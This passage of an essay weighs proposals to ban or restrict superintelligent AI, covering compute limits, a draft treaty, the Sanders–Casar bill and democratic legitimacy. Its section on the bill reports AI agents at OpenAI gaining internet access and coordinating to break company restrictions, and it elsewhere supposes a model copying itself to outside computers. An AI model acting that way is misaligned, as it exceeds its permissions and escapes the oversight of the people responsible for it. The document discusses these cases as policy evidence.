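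The approved list of techniques gives some protection, because developers could not legally use a newly discovered method in a monitored run. Better methods would therefore mostly help people who trained in secret. The arithmetic also does not show that a model trained with 10^24 operations is dangerous. If it is harmless, the limit could stay unchanged for some years while methods improved.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, by itself cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A government could lower its limits each year to match a steady trend, but another such jump might come with little warning, and keeping up would mean cutting the chip limit from sixteen to two at once.

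### The closing window

Barnett argues that governments should prepare now even if they don't yet want a ban. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments may one day decide that they have to restrain AI.
2. They could do so at present because the most powerful chips are in relatively few places, training needs many of them, and no model is yet catastrophically dangerous.
3. These conditions are eroding, and governments could not restore some of them.
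4. Nobody will be able to tell in advance when it is too late.
5. So governments should take inexpensive steps now to keep the option open.

He ranks the ways governments could lose the option by how easily they could recover it. They could overcome an AI company's political influence or persuade a rival to accept inspections after all. It would be difficult to gather chips that had spread around the world, and almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm or to recall a dangerous model that thousands had downloaded.

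Delaying a ban would also make it more intrusive to enforce. At first, a government would have to monitor only large data centers. If developers learned to train a dangerous model across many small sites, the government might have to enlist internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Once such a model existed, the government would have to control who ran it. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to prefer early restrictions.

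Suppose monitoring now would affect 50,000 people and monitoring later would affect 50 million. Monitoring now intrudes on fewer people on average if the chance that the government will otherwise need the larger system is more than one in a thousand. But this holds only if the early system prevents the later one. If training keeps getting more efficient anyway, the early system may grow to cover the 50 million too.

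The third premise is the best supported, since copied files and published ideas are hard to take back. The fourth is more troublesome, because if nobody can recognize the point of no return, an official can claim at any time that it is near and never be proved wrong. It therefore matters that Barnett's immediate recommendations are modest. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor them, require AI companies to report on their models' abilities, protect whistleblowers and negotiate with China.

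These steps resemble Bostrom's plan to build surveillance before anyone needs it, but they are far less dangerous because a register of data centers would be a poor tool for suppressing dissidents. The risk of abuse would grow if governments later added remote shutoff switches or began to track researchers, and a legislature could require a separate vote on each.

### Whether such a ban is an emergency measure

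The draft treaty has no expiry date and is meant to last until the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a record, built up over years, of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. Any change to the treaty would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in force. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large stocks of chips, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

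The treaty gives the head of its technical body something like an emergency power. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head may immediately change the training limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The US National Emergencies Act is much looser, since it lets a president renew an emergency alone every year. Still, if a country's criminal law automatically followed the treaty's list of forbidden research, a scientist's project could become a crime overnight without a vote in any legislature. Countries could avoid this by letting the technical body stop a project at once but delaying any criminal penalty until lawmakers approved the change.

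### A ban by ordinary statute

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go through Congress like any other law. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled it on 23 September 2026, ten weeks before the speech in which Sanders called AI a national emergency. The bill would pause advanced AI at least until safety rules written by a new Department of Artificial Intelligence are in place. After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

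In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Supporters of a ban cite incidents as well as forecasts. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points to one disclosed in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that developers don't fully control their current systems, though it doesn't show that a future system could overpower humanity.

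The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might qualify. The bill also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, which Roll Call reports would include the capacity to deceive humans. A developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know beforehand what is illegal. A limit on the number of operations in a training run is a cruder test of danger, but a developer can calculate before starting whether a run will exceed it.

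The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Barnett is right that nobody can verify that a model has been deleted, this is the weakest part of the bill, and its rules on approving plans in advance matter much more.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not voted on the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

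A ban in the United States alone might not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the country paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would not wait for them. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry is allowed to set its own safety rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

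Sanders had already proposed a different ban in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium ends only when a later law "expressly terminates" it. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, the moratorium would therefore continue if a divided Congress couldn't agree to end it.

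### What a president could do alone

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, took a much milder approach. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and their safety test results. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them, but only if the clusters were equivalent to at least some 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in the draft treaty.

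The order did not ban any training runs, and Biden did not need to declare a national emergency to require the reports. Critics nevertheless argued that he had stretched a law about military supplies to regulate a civilian industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. An executive order is a weak basis for a restriction meant to last for decades, because the next president can revoke it. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. At the threefold rate, a developer who needed 10^26 operations to train a model when Biden signed the order would need only about 4 × 10^24 for an equally capable one three years later, and would not have to report it.

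No American statute clearly allows a president to order every company in the country to stop training AI. The Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress must periodically renew, lets a president direct scarce materials and facilities toward national defense. A creative lawyer might argue that this power includes diverting chips from training. Because most advanced chips come from abroad, a president might also try the economic emergency powers that Trump used against foreign grid equipment.

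The courts would probably be skeptical of a presidential order to halt AI training, which would need a much clearer law behind it than any now in force. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. A few years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. In its tariff ruling of February 2026, the court refused to find a sweeping power in a statute that did not clearly grant it.

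There might be a case for giving the president a narrow power to pause one training run for a few days, for instance if a company reported that its model was copying itself to outside computers. Congress could define that power in advance and require a judge's approval to extend the pause. A general halt on all large runs doesn't need to happen that quickly, because training a leading model takes weeks or months and legislators have been debating the danger for years.

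### Which course concentrates power more

Critics object that enforcing a ban would create an authoritarian apparatus, because governments would know where all the powerful chips were, decide which research was legal, and monitor thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their plan are open to authoritarian abuse, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them.

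This reply assumes that superintelligence is possible fairly soon and that it would obey its makers, since otherwise they would not hold the power. It also assumes that one developer could get too far ahead for competitors and governments to restrain it, and that a ban would prevent superintelligence from being built at all rather than move the work into a secret government laboratory.

The second assumption fits poorly with the main reason Scher and colleagues want a ban, which is that they expect developers to be unable to control a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds one without a ban, a 20 percent chance that it obeys its makers, and a 50 percent chance that they then use it to establish a tyranny. The chance of tyranny by this route is 5 percent. If the chance of obedience were 80 percent, the chance of tyranny would be 20 percent. So the more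 pessimistic someone is about controlling AI, the weaker this reply becomes, and the more the case for a ban depends on preventing extinction.

The critics, too, must assume that the apparatus would spread well beyond data centers and a few thousand researchers, or that governments would keep it after the danger had passed. They must also assume that a freer alternative exists, which is plausible if superintelligence is many decades away or if several competing developers would keep one another in check. But a critic who agrees that a few people are about to gain unlimited power can't defend inaction on the grounds that it protects liberty.

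The ban would leave existing AI models in use, including those that make it cheap for a state to analyze its citizens' conversations. It might also favor governments over everyone else. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers, partly because governments would not sign it otherwise, and officials who wanted to violate the ban would most likely do so at those sites.

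Scher and colleagues propose to limit abuse by defining the powers narrowly, making enforcement transparent and having several countries share control. Shared control should help to prevent one country from using the treaty to dominate another, but it would do much less to protect AI researchers. The United States and China would each want the other to watch its own researchers closely, so neither government would have much reason to complain if the other went too far. Researchers would have to rely on their own country's courts, legislature and press for protection, and in China the ruling party controls all three.

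## Whether a government may act against a majority that does not see the danger

A ban or a surveillance law needs support from legislators, and they answer to voters who may not share their fears. Many voters care less about a remote danger than about prices or jobs. On a longtermist view, the people with the most at stake cannot vote because they have not been born. If each of a possible 100 trillion future people had a vote today, the 8 billion people now alive would cast about one vote in 12,500. But someone alive today would have to cast the rest on their behalf, which would in effect let that person rule the world.

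Elected governments often defy public opinion without doing anything undemocratic. Britain's Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, although most people wanted to keep it. Voters knew what Parliament had done and could have elected a new Parliament to reverse it. It is much harder to justify a government that overrules a vote, acts in secret or makes itself impossible to remove because it thinks the public is wrong about a danger.

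### An argument from Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The parties to this imagined agreement know general facts about politics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents or religion, or even which generation they belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on a set of equal liberties, including an equal right to vote and to hold office. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that the parties have a reason not to insist on political equality:

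1. Because the parties don't know their generation, they will choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that made extinction or permanent tyranny more likely. So the parties would care greatly about existential risk.
3. It is doubtful that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible.
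4. Some liberal but undemocratic system might do better, and nobody yet knows which system would do best.
5. So the parties have a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The third premise rests on three weaknesses of democratic decision-making. Voters are ignorant because one vote almost never changes a result, which makes studying politics a poor use of time. They are irrational for a similar reason, since a false political belief does them little harm and a moderate one may lose them friends. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters will notice soon. Porter and Gibbons cite the democracies' poor response to Covid-19, though they concede that most undemocratic governments were also unprepared for a much deadlier virus.

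They propose replacing the requirement of democracy with "political experimentalism", which would let societies try out different systems, such as epistocracy, which gives more power to the better informed, and lottocracy, which picks legislators by lot. They would not permit dictatorship, because Rawls's other liberties would stay in force.

Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know which system would minimize existential risk, and they allow that it might be democracy. They also claim only that the parties have a reason to drop the requirement, which other considerations could outweigh, above all Rawls's view that political equality supports people's self-respect.

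These caveats make the conclusion hard to deny but also weak. Probably no system *always* minimizes existential risk, so the third premise would be true of every constitution. Porter and Gibbons also accept that the parties might have reason to give up other liberties that got in the way. If so, freedom of speech is no more secure than the vote, which weakens the promise that the experiments would stay liberal.

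The experiments would be risky too. A country that took votes away from its less informed citizens would find it hard to reverse the decision, because the people with the best reason to end the experiment could no longer vote to end it. Porter and Gibbons, like Ord, count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so they should weigh the risk that the change becomes permanent. The results would be hard to interpret. As Porter and Gibbons point out, researchers can't wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system copes best, so they would have to judge each system by how well it handled lesser problems.

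Even if the argument succeeds, it is about which constitutions could be just. It doesn't entitle a government that holds office under a democratic constitution to ignore the voters, and neither does being right. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know what is best for a patient, but she has no right to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Rost also describes the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection that guardians would need virtue as well as knowledge, and that no identifiable group has ever shown enough of either.

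### Wise crowds and reformed democracies

Theorists known as epistemic democrats think that Porter and Gibbons underrate voters. They appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose 10,000 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51 percent chance of getting it right. The majority will then be right about 98 percent of the time. Porter and Gibbons reply that most voters probably have no better than an even chance of being right on many important issues, including existential risk. If each voter had a 49 percent chance, the majority would be right only about 2 percent of the time. Porter and Gibbons add that real voters don't meet the theorem's other conditions, such as independence, and that most ballots offer no option that deals with existential risk.

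Epistemic democrats argue that large, varied groups can outperform small groups of experts, and that voters can follow parties or commentators who know more than they do. Porter and Gibbons answer that a varied group still needs a minimum of competence, that parties often pander to voters' mistakes, and that people choose their sources partly for entertainment.

The replies show that a majority can be wrong, but not that it usually is. Nobody knows whether the average voter's chance of being right about existential risk is above or below one half.

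Reformers have tried to fix short-term thinking directly. Porter and Gibbons consider constitutional protection for future generations, ombudsmen to enforce it, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and chambers whose members are picked by lot or have a mandate to represent the future. They object that voters who cared more about the future without knowing more would make ignorant long-term decisions. They think chambers picked by lot are the most promising, because members would have time to hear experts and deliberate. But such chambers would mostly give advice. A chamber that screened out the least informed might do better.

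This is too high a standard for the reforms. They only have to make democracy good enough that abandoning it isn't worth the danger, not make it the best possible system. The complaint about weak powers is fairer. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse a few years later. Wales has had one since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but cannot overrule them.

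### The climate debate

Political theorists have argued about this problem most fully in the case of climate change, where the science is well established and voters have rejected measures to limit warming. In 2018, for example, voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax.

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means holding elections and respecting rights. In normal times a government can have both. When they conflict, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because nobody can enjoy democracy in a society that has collapsed, and concludes that legitimacy may then permit or even require authoritarian measures.

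He says the measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. The government also must not be the source of the danger. He says Chile's government did not meet this standard in 2019, when it responded to protests over a fare increase with soldiers and curfews. He presents the argument as a warning to prevent such emergencies, not as an endorsement of authoritarian rule.

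Mittiga thinks foundational legitimacy depends on a government's ability to protect people in the future as well as now, and this is the step in his argument that matters most for forecast dangers. He asks what should happen if a majority votes not to deal with an existential threat. If safety comes first, the vote apparently doesn't settle the matter. But by this standard hardly any government is legitimate, since hardly any could protect its people from a bad enough pandemic. An authoritarian successor would be no more legitimate unless it could protect people better, and no country can stabilize the climate alone.

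In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Jeremy Wallace (2025) reject the whole approach. Lazar's general theory is that rights keep their force in emergencies, and Wallace is a scholar of Chinese politics. They compare calling something a crisis to a declaration of love, and legally declaring an emergency to a marriage contract. By late 2024, 2,364 governments had declared climate emergencies, mostly with no legal effect.

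Emergency powers exist for situations too sudden for normal lawmaking. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, Lazar and Wallace write, but "there is time to make laws." People who want emergency powers anyway believe that democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot, and Lazar and Wallace regard this as a refusal of democracy. They also warn that powers used to get around a reluctant public remain available to the next ruler, as they did when Weimar's politicians made this mistake.

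They doubt that authoritarian rule would work in any case. Nobody can ensure that a ruler who cares about the climate takes power or stays in power. Authoritarian rulers also hear less of the truth. For example, some Chinese officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, and local people had no effective way to hold them to account.

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that Lazar and Wallace misread him. He agrees that emergency powers are justified only when necessary. Lazar and Wallace had linked his remark about limiting reproduction to China's one-child policy, but he says he meant contraception, tax incentives, and education and jobs for women. He also denies wanting rule by experts.

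He mainly disputes that an emergency has to be sudden and brief. He imagines an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless many countries work for decades to prevent it. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency, though neither sudden nor brief. He adds that there is no good evidence that either democratic or authoritarian governments do better on climate, and that yearly global emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. He also rejects the choice between Western democracy as it is and authoritarian rule. He wants mass protest, and citizens' assemblies picked by lot that have real legal authority.

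Mittiga is right that a slow danger can be as grave as a sudden one. But legislatures could deal with the asteroid in his example by ordinary law unless they refused to act, so the example leaves open what a government may do when the public or its representatives oppose action. His claim that nobody alleges authoritarian successes on climate is also too strong, because his own 2021 article credited several authoritarian governments with carrying out stringent climate policies.

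His assemblies are a better idea than his earlier theory suggests. They also change the dispute, because he now blames inaction mainly on fossil-fuel companies and other interests that he thinks have captured Western governments. If that is right, the remedy is to give the majority more power. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues agree with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer, but they don't think the type of government is the main constraint on climate policy.

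### Who handles disasters better

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported record harvests, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Sen attributes the difference to elections and public criticism, which give rulers a strong reason to act early.

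However, Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, more additional people died in India every eight years than had died in China's famine. Indian democracy prevented a famine that everybody would have seen but tolerated routine deaths that made no headlines. The danger from engineered pathogens is more like those deaths because it stays invisible until it strikes, so Sen's finding about famine offers limited comfort.

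Covid-19 offers evidence for both sides. *A Plague on Politics?* (Neblo and Wallace, 2021) compares China with the United States. Chinese authorities punished the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in December 2019, and told private laboratories to destroy samples of the virus. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that the virus might be spreading between people, but the public wasn't told until 20 January. If infections were doubling every week, the outbreak nearly doubled in those six days. China then locked down Wuhan and suppressed the virus at home within a few months, while the United States mounted perhaps the weakest central response of any wealthy country.

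Including other countries and later years changes the comparison. South Korea and New Zealand, both democracies, kept deaths very low before vaccines arrived. China dropped its controls abruptly in December 2022, when many of its oldest people were not fully vaccinated, and by some estimates well over a million people died within two months.

Porter and Gibbons don't dispute that today's democracies generally outperform today's autocracies, but they suggest that liberal institutions such as free speech and courts, rather than elections, may explain this. They also cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who found that any advantage democracies have on environmental problems is limited to those that are local or technically easy to solve. Both points may be right, but neither supports the case for letting a government override the public, because a government that doesn't face elections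 can usually silence the press too.

### Response risk

Cremer and Kemp (*Democratising Risk*, 2024; first released as a paper in 2021) worry more about the people who would override the majority. They use "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. They argue that the study of existential risk is especially prone to this because a small, unrepresentative group dominates it. The field's most influential writers tend to value a vast, technologically advanced future so highly that almost any sacrifice now could seem worthwhile. Cremer and Kemp consider Bostrom's surveillance proposal obviously useful to aspiring autocrats.

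They also think officials are the wrong people to trust in a crisis. Research on disasters shows that ordinary people seldom panic but those in charge often do, partly because they expect the public to. Cremer and Kemp call the result the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, the mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing people and deal with looters, amid reports of violence that often turned out to be false. Cremer and Kemp's own main example is the fear of nuclear war, which led the United States to build a huge system of secrecy and to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons.

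Their remedy is to send proposals for reducing extreme risks to deliberative assemblies, and then to the wider public for approval. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, that diverse groups reason better, and that voters are a safeguard because they are unlikely to approve a plan that sacrifices them.

Cremer and Kemp are persuasive about secrecy and about officials who expect the worst of the public. They also cite a finding that more people die in natural disasters where executives use more emergency provisions, but that finding is open to the same doubts as Bjørnskov and Voigt's result. Their claim about varied groups is subject to Porter and Gibbons's objection that such groups need a minimum of competence.

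The safeguard also protects the majority better than it protects minorities. In a national survey in March 1942, 59 percent of Americans approved of moving Japanese American citizens away from the Pacific coast. An assembly of frightened citizens might approve detaining foreign biologists just as readily.

Defenders of the field can reply that a warning may be true even if the people giving it have unusual values. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be terrible on almost anyone's values, and Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention does not depend on future generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that popularity doesn't show whether a moral view is true, and they don't oppose all strict measures. They complain that the field dismisses bans on dangerous technologies too quickly, and they note that citizens are often more cautious than experts, for example about nuclear power. More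 democracy might therefore lead to more bans on technologies and less surveillance.

### What the public thinks about AI

Arguments for overriding the majority assume that the majority is the obstacle, which looks doubtful in the case of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73 percent of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

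Other surveys that autumn found much the same:

- 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too quickly and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The majority includes 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.
- 66 percent want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less, in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
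- More than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported.

In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When a student association put the same statement to Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that an epistocracy would take existential risk more seriously than ordinary voters do.

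People can support regulation without supporting every measure. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. A government could fairly claim public support for safety standards, but it would have a much weaker claim to support for a general halt.

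People can also tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up. Navigator Research found that AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy as a priority, so a legislator who ignores it may lose few votes. That is one plausible reason Congress has not acted. Distrust may be another, since Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Navigator's respondents put the most trust in independent experts outside government and industry. Voters can hand regulation to such experts through an ordinary statute and take it back later, which gains some of the benefit of expertise without taking away anyone's vote.

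Rejecting a measure is different from never having been asked about it. Washington's voters rejected a particular tax, though many may still have wanted lower emissions. Americans have never voted on a ban on superintelligence, and Congress hasn't voted on Sanders's bill. Answers to broad questions about guardrails don't show what people think of polygraphs for AI researchers or prison terms for unauthorized training. A government that wants such measures therefore can't claim that the public has either consented to them or refused them. The same is true of AI companies that want to build superintelligence. Rost notes an argument that nobody may build it without the consent of humanity as a whole, which no company has sought.

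### Agreeing in advance

A public can agree in calm times to measures that it would have no time to debate in a crisis. Scarry's example of Switzerland's nuclear shelters shows that such planning can be democratic. Lazar and Wallace offer another example. After British Columbia ignored local knowledge while fighting wildfires, the Tsilhqot'in Nation pressed for changes, and First Nations, municipalities and the province now share emergency planning. They settle and practice the plans beforehand. Local people can decide how to evacuate, for instance, while the province moves supplies. In RevDem's *why eco authoritarianism is not the solution* (2025), Lazar and Wallace admit that the scheme is still untested, but they see a place for well-designed emergency legislation.

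For consent of this kind to mean much, the law has to be specific. A statute that allowed a short pause in one AI training run, for example, could specify which test result would trigger the pause, who would decide, and when it would end. If a law let ministers do "whatever is necessary", the public would not know what it was consenting to.

Citizens' assemblies can help where an issue is too technical or too remote for an election campaign. Organizers pick perhaps a hundred people by lot. These members hear from experts and opponents over several weekends and then vote on recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its near-total ban on abortion. The members recommended a much more liberal law, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. France's climate assembly fared worse. President Macron had promised to pass on its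 proposals "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

An assembly shows what people might think if they had time to study a question. If 30 percent of the public favors a measure, a random group of 100 has almost no chance of starting with a majority for it. If the group ends with a majority in favor, members have changed their minds. Luck matters more on a close question. If 45 percent of the public is in favor, about one group in eight will start with a majority. An assembly's vote is therefore a good reason to hold a referendum or a legislative debate, but a poor substitute for either when liberty is at stake.

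Advance consent has other limits. A majority can't consent on behalf of the few thousand scientists whom a law would monitor, so those scientists would still need access to the courts. Consent also weakens as new generations who never gave it grow up under the law. And nobody can consent for the unborn, who would presumably want to inherit both a habitable planet and the power to change their government.

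The hardest case is when the public has heard the evidence, debated it and still voted no. Officials who remain convinced can publish more evidence, use the powers they already have, ask again or resign in protest. If they are right about the danger, everyone may still die because of a bad vote. But officials who are wrong can be just as sure. The planners who forced sterilization on people in India were confident that the public didn't understand the danger, and it took an election to stop them.
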